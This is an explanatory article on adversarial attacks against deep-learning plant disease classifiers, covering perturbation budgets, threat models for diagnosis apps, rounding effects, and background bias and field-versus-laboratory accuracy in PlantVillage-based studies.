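# Adversarial attacks on plant disease classifiers, and how to detect them

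## How plant disease classifiers work and how images can be altered to mislead them

A plant disease classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a leaf and returns the name of a disease or the label "healthy". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which run the photograph through a long series of simple calculations. These calculations use millions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training on labelled photographs. A grower with a phone can use a classifier to get a diagnosis where no plant pathologist is available, and the better ones are right more than 99% of the time on the usual test photographs. But as with other image classifiers, someone can make them name the wrong disease, or report a sick leaf as healthy, by shifting the photograph's colours by amounts too small to notice.

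In *A Study of Adversarial Attacks and Detection on Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Identification*, Luo, Li and Zheng (2021) aimed to measure how much four standard attacks of this kind lower the accuracy of four networks commonly used for leaf diagnosis, and to test whether a second program could detect the altered photographs. They describe theirs as the first study of attack and detection in plant disease identification.

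### From photograph to diagnosis

Suppose a grower photographs an apple leaf and uploads the picture to a web service. The picture is a grid of pixels, each made up of three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The network takes pictures of one fixed size, so the service first shrinks the photograph. A common size is 224 × 224 pixels. Luo and colleagues tested four networks, three of which take this size (the fourth, Inception V3, takes 299 × 299). *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification and Detection* (Canoski, Spasev and colleagues, 2026) also uses it. Shrinking loses a lot of detail, since one grape collection in that benchmark holds pictures of 3,000 × 3,000 pixels, and each pixel in the smaller picture replaces about 179 of the original ones. The smaller picture consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The software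 typically divides each number by 255, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and passes the list to the network.

The network turns those 150,528 numbers into one score for each possible label. The apple classifiers of Luo and colleagues had, in their finer version, four labels: healthy, scab, black rot and cedar apple rust. A last formula, the softmax, converts the scores z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

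$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The probabilities add up to 1, and the program reports the most probable label. If scab scores 2.0, black rot 1.5, healthy 0 and rust −1, scab gets 56% and black rot 34%. Scab's score is only 0.5 higher than black rot's, so anything that raises black rot's score relative to scab's by more than 0.5 changes the diagnosis. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) proposed diagnosis by smartphone and noted that the whole calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

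Training such a network from scratch takes more leaf photographs and computing power than most builders have, so they use transfer learning, which means adapting a network already trained for another task. They usually start with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs in 1,000 categories. They replace its output layer, which has 1,000 outputs, with one that has an output for each leaf label, then continue training on leaf photographs, a step called fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned every weight in the network. But *AgriPath* (2026), a comparison of crop disease classifiers, froze most layers of its convolutional baselines and fine-tuned only the last stage and the new output layer.

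Mohanty and colleagues measured how much pre-training helps. On PlantVillage, a public collection of leaf photographs, the network GoogLeNet reached 99.35% accuracy with pre-training and 98.37% when trained from scratch. The gap widened when only a fifth of the photographs were used for training, with 98.21% accuracy for the pre-trained network and 94.29% for the one trained from scratch. Ten years later, fine-tuning an ImageNet network on PlantVillage is still the dominant method, according to *AgroVisNet* (2026).

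The two main families of network are convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the picture and applies the same weights at every position. Its early layers respond to local features such as an edge or a patch of colour, and later layers combine these over wider areas. A vision transformer first cuts the picture into squares, so a picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 squares of 16 × 16. It turns each square into a list of numbers, then weighs every square against every other in a step called self-attention. This lets the network relate a spot near the stalk to a spot at the tip from the start. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, describe this reach as the main contrast with convolution. *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2025) suggests that relying on local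 features may hold convolutional networks back on field photographs, where symptoms vary and other leaves get in the way, though these networks remain more common in research.

Convolutional networks and transformers are similar in size (about 25.6 million weights for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and 22.1 million for the small transformer ViT-S/16), and the same basic method of attack works on both. Software can compute how much a score would change if a given pixel value changed, and that information is enough for an attacker to build on.

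### Adversarial images and the size of a change

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it, though a person would still label it correctly. The term "adversarial examples" goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that made the network label x + r as l while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. For every network and sample they tested, they found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original. This kind of attack does not change the network's weights. Tampering with the training photographs is a different kind of attack, called poisoning.

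A targeted attack tries to make the classifier output one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label and is therefore easier. Luo and colleagues studied untargeted attacks. When the only labels are healthy and diseased, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong answer. With four labels, they differ. An untargeted attack on a scabbed leaf succeeds equally if the classifier outputs "black rot" or "healthy", although the first error could lead a grower to spray for the wrong fungus and the second could lead them not to spray at all.

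The second half of the definition, that a person would still label the image correctly, is hard to check because, for leaves, the person must be able to tell scab from black rot. Researchers mostly measure the distance between the original and altered images instead, and assume that a small distance means an unnoticeable change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) covers the three distances in common use. L0 is the number of pixels that differ. L2 is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. These distances can rank the same alterations quite differently, as a calculation on a 224 × 224 photograph with values from 0 to 1 shows.

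| Change to the photograph | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 1/255 | 50,176 | 1.52 | 0.004 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| A square of 50 × 50 pixels goes from black to white | 2,500 | 86.6 | 1 |

Measured by L2, a faint change across the whole picture is nearly the same size as a single white speck. L∞ gives that speck the same size as a white square covering 5% of the picture. Luo and colleagues chose L∞ because they judged that it agrees better with human perception. Carlini and Wagner did not name a best measure, and held that no distance measures perceived similarity perfectly.

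Most work on whole-image changes uses L∞ and sets a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. Luo and colleagues tried budgets from 0.2/255 to 4/255. A patch attack can change the pixels in a small region by any amount but leaves the rest of the photograph untouched, so an L∞ budget doesn't apply and the attack is limited by the size of the region instead.

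### What 1/255 means in a stored photograph

Stored colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is one step, such as a green value going from 142 to 143. On a scale from 0 to 1, that step is 1/255, or about 0.004. With a budget of 1/255, each of the 150,528 values can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same.

Budgets can be compared only when they use the same pixel scale. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) misled GoogLeNet with a budget of 0.007. This corresponds to one step in an 8-bit image, not the almost two steps it would be on a scale from 0 to 1, because GoogLeNet's software converts pixel values to a different range before passing them to the network.

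Attack programs calculate with fractions, and fractions do not survive saving. At a budget of 0.2/255, the smallest that Luo and colleagues used, a value of 142 becomes at most 142.2 or at least 141.8, and rounding to the nearest whole number returns 142 in both cases. The attack is gone. Other conventions exist; *DMS* (2024), a paper on this loss, also lists rounding up and cutting off the decimals. Cutting off the decimals turns 141.8 into 141, a full step and five times the intended change. So an adversarial image at 0.2/255 can exist as a list of fractions in the computer's memory, just before the network, but not as an ordinary file of 224 × 224 pixels. (A larger file might smuggle some of it through: if one step up in 36 of 179 original pixels averages out to 0.2 of a step, and the shrinking software keeps fractions, the network receives the fraction. An attacker would have to plan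 for that.)

*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) examined how much published work this problem affects. It found that 29 of 35 attack methods were affected in principle. It also tested 20 public attack programs, comparing their success rates before and after converting pixel values to whole numbers. The rate fell for 14 programs, and for eight of them it fell by more than 50 percentage points, in some cases from 100% to 10%. A success rate reported without mentioning rounding may therefore apply to images that cannot be saved.

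However, Carlini and Wagner made the ImageNet version of Inception v3 mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which moves values by one whole step. The apple-leaf study used the same architecture.

### Why tiny changes add up

It seems odd that a change of one step in 255 could matter to a program that copes with different cameras and weather. The explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues starts from the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

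$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Let s be the lead of "scab" over "black rot". An attacker who may move each value by at most ε, and who wants the lead to shrink, lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each move then pushes the same way, and none cancels another. If m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, the lead falls by

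$$\varepsilon \times m \times n$$

For a photograph of 150,528 values, an average weight size of 0.001 and a change of 1/255 per value, the total effect is 0.001 × 150,528 / 255, or about 0.59. Each value contributes an average of about four millionths. The scabbed leaf described above had a lead of 0.5, so the change turns its diagnosis into black rot. The 0.001 is only an illustration, and a classifier with smaller weights or a larger lead would need a larger change. More input values increase the total effect without making the change more visible, because each value still moves by only 1/255.

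Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each value is equally likely to go up or down, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, and its typical size grows with the square root of n instead of n. When all the weights have size 0.001, the typical shift is about 0.0015, some 388 times smaller than the deliberate one. Szegedy and colleagues found a similar contrast with handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read but still left 51% of them correctly labelled. Good accuracy on grainy photos therefore does not show that a classifier can withstand an attack.

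The arithmetic is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and an attack with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The budget is large partly because standard digit images have only 784 values, while the leaf photograph has 192 times as many.

Researchers dispute whether this also explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because designers build these networks from nearly linear parts to make training easier. In a deep network, the gradient (a list of how strongly each input value affects the score for a particular photograph) takes the place of the fixed weights. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted but proposed another, based on the angle of the boundary between two classes.

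Later measurements give mixed support to the linear explanation. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) used the linear approximation to predict the smallest budget that would mislead a network on individual test images, and the predictions held for small changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to the next. It found more switches in adversarial directions than in random ones, which contradicts the assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie on one piece. These results may be compatible, since a change to an image can cross many pieces whose slopes barely differ. The sum above explains how tiny changes can add up, but whether they would mislead a given leaf classifier has to be tested.

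### What the attacker knows, and what a test measures

To push every pixel value in the right direction, the attacker needs the signs of the gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's structure and all its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. The procedure is the same as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the classifier's outputs, or a different but similar model to practise on. Gupta and Passerone class attacks that use a practice model separately, as gray-box attacks, but usage varies. Practising on another model can work because adversarial images can transfer, meaning that an image made to mislead one model also misleads another. Szegedy and colleagues saw transfer even between networks trained on entirely separate sets of images. Carlini and Wagner cited transfer as their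 reason for assuming full knowledge in their tests, since an attacker without it can train a substitute model.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked test images that it still labels correctly, and the figure means little without the budget and the attack. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) gives the strict version, in which an image counts only if the classifier labels it correctly under every change within the budget:

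$$\Pr\left[F(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon\right]$$

F(x′) is the label the classifier gives the altered image, and y is the correct label. Testers cannot try every permitted alteration, because even if each colour value can change by at most 1/255, a 224 × 224 photograph has up to 3^150,528 permitted versions. Instead, they run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. The resulting accuracy is an estimate, and it is too high whenever the attack fails on an image that another permitted alteration would have caused the classifier to mislabel.

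Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, tested two attacks on the same classifier for handwritten digits, which had a clean accuracy of 98.63%. Both attacks had a budget of 0.15, or about 38/255. An attack that takes a single step left 60.20% of all test images correctly labelled, and an attack that takes 20 smaller steps left 32.47%. Running only the single-step attack would therefore have given a robust accuracy nearly twice as high.

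The base of the percentage also matters. Some testers use all test images, while others use only those the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. For the digit classifier, the two methods give similar figures, 32.5% and 32.9%. But if a leaf classifier labels 60% of test images correctly before an attack and 30% after it, the result is 30% by the first method and 50% by the second.

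## Who could alter a leaf image, and with what access

Most people with some access to a real diagnosis app, such as growers, pesticide sellers or someone on the same wifi network, have much less access than a white-box attack requires, and they often have an easier way to get what they want. A tester should therefore start with a threat model, a short written statement of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do.

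### Writing down a threat model

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lists the questions that a threat model should answer. Does the attacker need a particular wrong label, or will any do? What do they know about the classifier, and how often can they query it? Do they choose the starting photograph, and what may they change? Does the attacker or the defender move first? A defender can collect examples of an attack and retrain on them only if they move second; otherwise they have to withstand attacks that nobody has tried yet.

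For the permitted changes they distinguish five cases, which would look like this for a leaf classifier:

| What the attacker may send | Example with a scabbed apple leaf |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given photograph, changed so little that nobody could tell it from the original |
| Content-preserving change | The same photograph, visibly altered but still clearly that leaf |
| Non-suspicious input | Any picture that passes for a genuine leaf photograph |
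| Content-constrained input | Any picture that shows a scabbed leaf |
| Unconstrained input | Any picture at all |

Tests with a small perturbation budget come closest to the first row. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would be limited to the changes in that row, and found no compelling example. Attackers may prefer a subtle change, but if it fails, they can make a larger one or start from another picture.

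Suppose a crop insurer pays for blight damage based on an app's diagnosis, and a policyholder with healthy plants wants to make a false claim. The policyholder needs the app to return one particular label, blight. They can start from any photograph and know nothing about the model's weights, but the image they submit must look like a leaf to a claims clerk. This is a targeted black-box attack with non-suspicious inputs. Robust accuracy measured against an attacker with full knowledge of the model and a perturbation budget of 1/255 is almost useless for predicting how well the app would resist it.

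### Intercepting an upload

Luo and colleagues consider a different attacker, who intercepts a photograph that a grower sends from a phone to a web service, turns it into an adversarial image and passes it on. The service then misdiagnoses the plant, and the grower treats it too late.

Some current apps do work by upload. Plantix, an advisory app used mostly in India, needs an internet connection for diagnosis, and only its disease library works offline, according to *Plant protection application app*, a page by ICRISAT, the crop research institute that submitted the app to a catalogue of farming tools. The app can process up to 250,000 photographs a day, according to *Detecting and managing crop pests and diseases with AI* by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Plantix also sells access to its classifier, so another organisation's app can send a photograph and receive a diagnosis,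 a confidence score and a treatment plan. The agrochemical company Syngenta made over a million such requests in 12 months, and the non-profit Digital Green uses the service in a WhatsApp and Telegram chatbot.

To carry out the attack, someone needs to control a point between the phone and the server, such as a rogue wifi hotspot, and have the classifier's weights or a good substitute. But anyone who controls that point can replace the photograph with one of a healthy leaf, and the grower wouldn't see the swap if the service sends back only text. They could also leave the photograph alone and change the reply to "healthy". Neither method requires any knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about road signs. A carefully computed sticker might make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but knocking the sign over is easier and always works.

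Ordinary web encryption (HTTPS) blocks all three versions. The phone checks that it has reached the real server, and both sides reject any message that someone has changed on the way. A detector for adversarial images could catch only the first version, because a swapped photograph is a genuine one and a changed reply doesn't involve an image. Encryption doesn't help if malicious software on the phone alters the picture before it is sent, and a photograph sent through a chatbot passes through several companies' systems, each of which has to protect it.

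A motive for altering a leaf image is harder to find than a method. A pesticide retailer might profit if growers saw disease where there was none. According to *Plantix Crop Doctor*, a page by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), more than 20,000 retailers were using Plantix to supply chemicals to farmers by February 2023. The same page says that Plantix takes no commission on pesticide sales, so its operator doesn't earn more when a false diagnosis sells a spray. A dishonest retailer could more simply mislead farmers at the counter, since ICRISAT notes that farmers largely depend on local vendors for advice.

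### A user who alters their own photograph

A user controls the whole image, so encryption does not stop them from altering it. This user could be the insurance claimant above or a grower hiding disease from a buyer. Either could compute an adversarial image by querying the app many times, but it is quicker to photograph a neighbour's plant instead.

An attacker could also change nothing and submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. This would not take long with current apps. Plantix gives its accuracy as about 73–74% on real field photographs and about 95% on a curated test set. If errors were independent, five field photographs would produce at least one wrong diagnosis 79% of the time. In practice, errors cluster on difficult plants, and a claimant who needs one particular label would wait longer. ICRISAT puts the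 app's accuracy in farmers' fields above 93%, but Plantix's lower figure is more credible because the company has no reason to understate its accuracy.

Misleading uploads can also do harm beyond a single diagnosis. According to GSMA, Plantix combines diagnoses with locations and times to track outbreaks by district and send alerts to farmers. Someone trying to fake an outbreak could upload genuine pictures of diseased leaves with false locations, and a detector for adversarial images would miss them because the images themselves are unaltered.

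An insurer could get better protection from measures outside the classifier, such as requiring several photographs taken inside the app or sending an inspector before paying a large claim. Gilmer and colleagues likewise advise defenders to consider changes to the whole system before trying to secure the classifier.

### Models copied from a phone

PlantVillage Nuru, an app that Penn State University and several agricultural organisations developed for African farmers, runs its model on the phone, so it works without an internet connection. The user points the camera at a leaf, and the app marks the symptoms on the screen. In *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020) call offline use critical in rural Africa, where few people have internet access. AgriScan, a 30.4 MB Android app presented in *Edge-Enabled Mobile App for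 Smart Agriculture Using Multi-Sensor Inputs* (2025), is a more recent app that runs its model on the phone.

Running the model on the phone leaves no upload to intercept, but the phone must then store the model's weights, so anyone who installs the app has a copy of them. A developer can encrypt the weights, which slows copying, but the phone still has to decrypt them to use them. A skilled attacker could therefore gain white-box access and test any number of altered images in private.

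They would still need a way to get an altered image in front of the classifier. Nuru reads a live camera view on the grower's own phone, so the attacker would have to show it a screen or a print. That can work in principle, since Mrisho and colleagues tested the app on photographs displayed on a laptop, but a change of one step in 255 is unlikely to survive a screen and a second camera. A user who wants a wrong answer from their own phone doesn't need an altered image, because they can point the camera at another leaf. A copied model is more useful against a server that runs the same one. Nuru does have some server traffic, since it sends its data to online dashboards once the phone is on wifi, according to CGIAR, the research network whose centres helped to build it.

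### Public models and their fine-tuned descendants

An attacker may not need to copy the leaf classifier. Luo and colleagues argue that knowing which public network it was fine-tuned from is enough for an effective white-box attack. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, tested this type of attack on face and speech recognition.

They took a public face-recognition network, kept its weights fixed and trained only a new output layer, in the main test for five people. The last fixed layer produces 4,096 numbers, called activations, and the new layer multiplies them by its own weights to get a score for each person. The attacker knows the fixed part but not the new weights. So they compute a picture that makes one activation, number i, very large and keeps the others at zero. Leaving out a constant, the score for person k is then

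$$z_k = W_{k,i}\,x_i$$

where x_i is the large activation and W_{k,i} is the unknown weight that connects it to person k. Whoever has the largest weight wins, and a large enough x_i makes the win overwhelming. With two people and weights of 0.02 and 0.01, an activation of 1,000 puts the scores 10 apart, and the softmax turns that into more than 99.99% confidence. The attacker doesn't know in advance who will win, but can try another activation if it is the wrong person.

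About 88% of the pictures made this way produced one of the five names with at least 99% confidence, compared with 12.6% of photographs of random strangers. Triggering all five names took 48 attempts on average. An ordinary black-box attack needed about a million queries to reach 76%.

This is weaker evidence for an attack on leaf apps than it seems. Rezaei and Liu put no limit on how far the picture could change, and usually started from a blank one, so they did not show that a nearly unchanged photograph would work. Their attack also weakened as they retrained more of the network, though they still considered it effective. The main face experiment is therefore a poor match for the fully fine-tuned apple classifiers of Luo and colleagues, though it is closer to the mostly frozen convolutional baselines in *AgriPath*. The crafted pictures were also easy to detect from their activations. Rezaei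 and Liu aimed for an activation of 1,000, while the largest they saw for a normal face was 47. When they aimed for 200 or less, almost none of the pictures worked.

*Headless Horseman* (2020) also reports that fine-tuned models can be attacked without knowledge of the training data or labels, and advises against using public neural networks for sensitive applications without precautions. Testing is needed to show how often small changes that fool one leaf classifier also fool another.

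Rezaei and Liu designed their attack for face and voice locks, where the attacker has no picture or recording of the right person. They point out that an attacker who had one could just use it. Someone attacking a plant disease classifier nearly always has a suitable picture, because anyone can find one of apple scab.

### A sticker on a leaf or lens

*AgroPatch AutoStrike for adversarial patch attacks on plant disease detection models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that attackers could mislead drones and farm robots by putting camouflaged stickers on plants or camera lenses. An attacker would need physical access to the plant or the camera, but no access to the network or the image file.

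An attacker using a printed sticker would still need to know what to print. Wu and colleagues call patch attacks more practical than white-box attacks, but their method uses the model's attention scores and gradients to place and compute the patch. An attacker without access to the model would have to compute the patch on a similar one and hope it also worked on the target. The sticker must also keep working as the light, angle and distance change. The "Threat models" section of their paper lists the classifiers they attacked but doesn't describe an attacker.

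A competitor or a vandal might have a reason to fool a classifier with a sticker, but someone standing in the field could also pick off the diseased leaves, smear mud on the lens or damage the crop directly. A sticker makes more sense if the attacker wants a camera to keep making the same mistake for weeks without anyone noticing.

### What each wrong diagnosis costs

Luo and colleagues name delayed treatment and economic loss as the harms from an attack. A missed disease delays treatment, while a false diagnosis leads to treatment the plant didn't need. The costs of these two errors can differ greatly.

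In African cassava, for example, the two main virus diseases, cassava mosaic disease and cassava brown streak disease, are arguably the greatest causes of economic loss, according to Mrisho and colleagues. Farmers control both by planting resistant varieties, pulling up infected plants early and choosing healthy stems for planting. If an app labels an infected plant as healthy, the plant stays in the field as a source of infection, and the farmer may carry the virus into the next crop by planting its stems. If the app labels a healthy plant as infected, the farmer loses that plant and its stems. One missed infection can therefore do more harm than one false alarm, although labelling a whole healthy field as infected would do more harm than either. Mistaking one virus for the other matters less, since the control measures are the same.

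Accuracy does not show these differences. In a field of 100 plants with 10 infected, a classifier that labels every plant healthy is 90% accurate, and so is one that finds all 10 infections but also labels 10 healthy plants as infected. An attack test should therefore count missed diseases and false diagnoses separately.

When the Nuru app checks six leaves per plant, an attacker would usually have to mislead it on several of them. Mrisho and colleagues found that Nuru identified symptoms correctly in 65% of cases in 2020, and that checking six leaves per plant in the field raised its accuracy to 74–88%.

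### Real attacks, and why to test without one

The studies of leaf classifiers discussed so far describe no real attack on a plant disease app. Luo and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both justify their work by pointing to what an attacker could do. An attack might have gone unnoticed, since a grower whose app is often wrong has no reason to suspect one.

Evidence from other fields also suggests that computed attacks are rare. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concluded that machine learning security incidents are less common than other security incidents. People do fool classifiers by simpler means. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples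 from Twitter of users tricking an app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, including one that used a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

It can still be useful to test a classifier that nobody is likely to attack. If a diagnosis changes when each colour value moves by one step, it depends partly on patterns that no plant pathologist would use, and ordinary test photographs may not reveal this. The test also takes little work, because a change that small can't turn scab into rust, so the tester can reuse the existing labels. But random noise of the same strength rarely has any effect, so failing the test doesn't mean that the classifier will fail in the field. Gilmer and colleagues consider ordinary image changes that were left out of training a more reliable test of performance in the field, though still a limited one.

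Acting on the result is a separate decision, because hardening a classifier often lowers its clean accuracy. Let a₀ and a₁ be the clean accuracies before and after hardening, and r₀ and r₁ the accuracies on attacked images. If a share q of incoming photographs comes from attackers, and every error costs the same, hardening pays when

$$q > \frac{a_0 - a_1}{(a_0 - a_1) + (r_1 - r_0)}$$

A leaf classifier that lost 3 percentage points of accuracy on clean photographs and gained 57 on attacked ones would break even when the attacked share, q, was 3/60, or one photograph in 20. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an example from general image classification in which the threshold was 7.1%. Nothing on record suggests that attackers send anywhere near either share of the photographs a plant disease app receives.

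## Measuring the classifier before any attack

An attack result compares a classifier's accuracy before and after an attack, so it can be no more reliable than the accuracy measured beforehand. Luo and colleagues' apple-leaf networks score almost perfectly before any attack. But all the photographs used come from PlantVillage, and a network can score well on that collection without being able to recognise disease in an orchard.

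### The apple leaves and their near-perfect scores

The apple part of PlantVillage has 3,171 photographs: 1,645 of healthy leaves, 630 of scab, 621 of black rot and 275 of cedar apple rust. Luo and colleagues trained each network on 80% of them and kept the other 20%, about 634 photographs, for testing. They built one version with all four labels and another that only separates healthy leaves from diseased ones.

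| Network | Clean accuracy, healthy or diseased | Clean accuracy, four labels |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% | 99.67% |
| ResNet-101 | 99.84% | 100% |
| Inception V3 | 100% | 100% |
| DenseNet-121 | 100% | 100% |

One error in 634 photographs gives an accuracy of 99.84%, and two give about 99.7%, so the eight results contain roughly three errors in total. That is too few to show that any of these networks is better than another.

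A perfect test score does not rule out errors. A network with a true error rate of p labels n independent photographs all correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 634 photographs, this probability drops to 5% when the error rate is about 0.5%. But only about 55 of the test photographs show cedar apple rust, and for those it drops to 5% when the error rate is about 5%, so a network that misses one rusted leaf in 20 could, with some luck, still get a perfect score.

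Healthy leaves make up 52% of the photographs, so a program that labels every leaf healthy would be 52% accurate. If an attack lowers a four-label network's accuracy to about 52%, only separate counts for each label can show whether the network is missing every disease.

The calculation above also assumes that every photograph shows a different leaf, but the photographers often took several pictures of the same leaf while turning it, according to *Lightweight frequency-aware hybrid vision transformer for fine-grained plant disease recognition*. With three pictures per leaf and a random 80/20 split, 96% of the test pictures would have at least one other picture of the same leaf in the training set. The network could then score well partly by recognising leaves it had already seen. Luo and colleagues report only the ratio of their split, not whether they kept pictures of the same leaf together.

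### Backgrounds that give away the label

PlantVillage contains about 54,300 photographs of leaves from 14 crops, in 38 classes such as "tomato, late blight" or "apple, healthy". *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022) reports that the photographers worked outdoors, in sun or under cloud, and laid each detached leaf on a grey or black sheet, although *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (2026) describes the conditions as a controlled laboratory. Outdoors, light and camera settings can differ from one session to the next. If someone photographs scab on a sunny morning and black rot on a cloudy afternoon, the brightness of the sheet is enough to tell the two diseases apart.

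Noyan tested whether the sheet reveals the label by reducing each photograph to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learned to predict the class from those pixels and was right for 49.0% of the test photographs. Noyan compares this with 2.6% for random guessing among 38 classes. A stricter comparison is always naming the largest class, oranges with citrus greening, which would score about 10%. As a control, Noyan ran the same procedure on handwritten digits, where the background should contain no clue, and it scored 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

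Removing the background may not solve the problem, since light and camera settings also affect the leaf. Noyan tried to show this by predicting the class from the picture's blurriness alone. Accuracy was 11.7% for whole photographs and 10.0% for leaves without backgrounds. Noyan took both as well above chance, but always naming the largest class gives 10%, so the experiment adds little support to the argument, plausible as it is.

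The eight-pixel test shows that the backgrounds contain a clue, but not whether a network trained on whole photographs uses it. When Mohanty and colleagues trained on leaves without backgrounds, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so a network can do without the background. Two recent studies tested trained networks on images that show little except the background.

In *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) tested a network on 15 PlantVillage classes. It correctly labelled 98.97% of the original photographs, 96.62% of those showing only the leaf and 23.58% of those showing only the background. Always naming the largest class would give 15.5%. But they had already trained this network on leaves with blank or random backgrounds to make it ignore the background, and they don't report the same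 comparison for the network before that training. The masks that separated leaf from background also left the leaf's outline visible, and because they relied on colour, some brown, diseased tissue may have remained in the background pictures.

Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, trained four convolutional networks on whole photographs and tested them on squares of 20 × 20 pixels, mostly background, enlarged to full size. On 15 PlantVillage classes, the networks averaged 12.9% accuracy, against 6.7% for random guessing. If these were the same 15 classes that Molhi and colleagues used, always guessing the largest class would have scored higher than 12.9%. Dalal and colleagues checked for unequal class sizes in four other datasets, and in one of them, a weed dataset, the apparent effect almost disappeared. Their PlantVillage result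 is therefore weak evidence that networks use the background. Because the enlarged grey squares don't resemble any training image, it is also weak evidence that networks ignore the background.

The clue exists, but how much networks rely on it is unknown. Noyan's 49% also covers all 38 classes, and some of it may come from telling crops apart, which would not help distinguish four kinds of apple leaf. Repeating the eight-pixel test on the apple photographs would be quick and would show whether the clue helps there too. If a network does rely on the sheet, an attacker could change its diagnosis by altering only the sheet, and we would learn little from the attack about how the network handles leaves on a tree.

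### From laboratory photographs to the field

Testing a network on photographs from outside PlantVillage is the most direct way to find out whether a high PlantVillage score predicts accuracy in an orchard. Mohanty and colleagues did this in 2016, and accuracy fell from 99% to about 31%.

*AgriPath* repeats the comparison on a larger scale. Its full dataset has 111,307 photographs from public collections, covering 65 combinations of crop and disease, and each is marked as laboratory or field. The main experiments use a more balanced subset of 28,482. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 combines recall, the share of a class's photographs that the network finds, with precision, the share of the network's answers naming that class that are right.

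$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Here it ranges from 0 to 100, and random guessing scores 1.9.

| Training photographs | Network | Laboratory test | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and field | ResNet-50 | 97.2 | 69.9 |
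| Laboratory and field | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 97.1 | 74.6 |
| Laboratory only | ResNet-50 | 96.7 | 4.3 |
| Laboratory only | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 97.5 | 6.3 |
| Field only | ResNet-50 | 13.4 | 73.2 |
| Field only | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 12.8 | 78.8 |

Part of the fall from 96.7 to 4.3 comes from the way the dataset is built. Some diseases, such as Phaeosphaeria leaf spot of corn, appear only in field photographs. *AgriPath* takes all its laboratory corn photographs from PlantVillage, which does not include that disease. A network trained only on laboratory photographs therefore has no examples of it and cannot predict its label.

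A fairer comparison uses a convolutional network trained on both laboratory and field photographs, and 12 classes with similar numbers of each. The network scored 82.0 on field photographs, 11.8 points lower than on laboratory photographs. For eight classes with mostly laboratory photographs, the gap was 26.4 points. These figures are rough because each class had only 11 to 23 field photographs in the test set.

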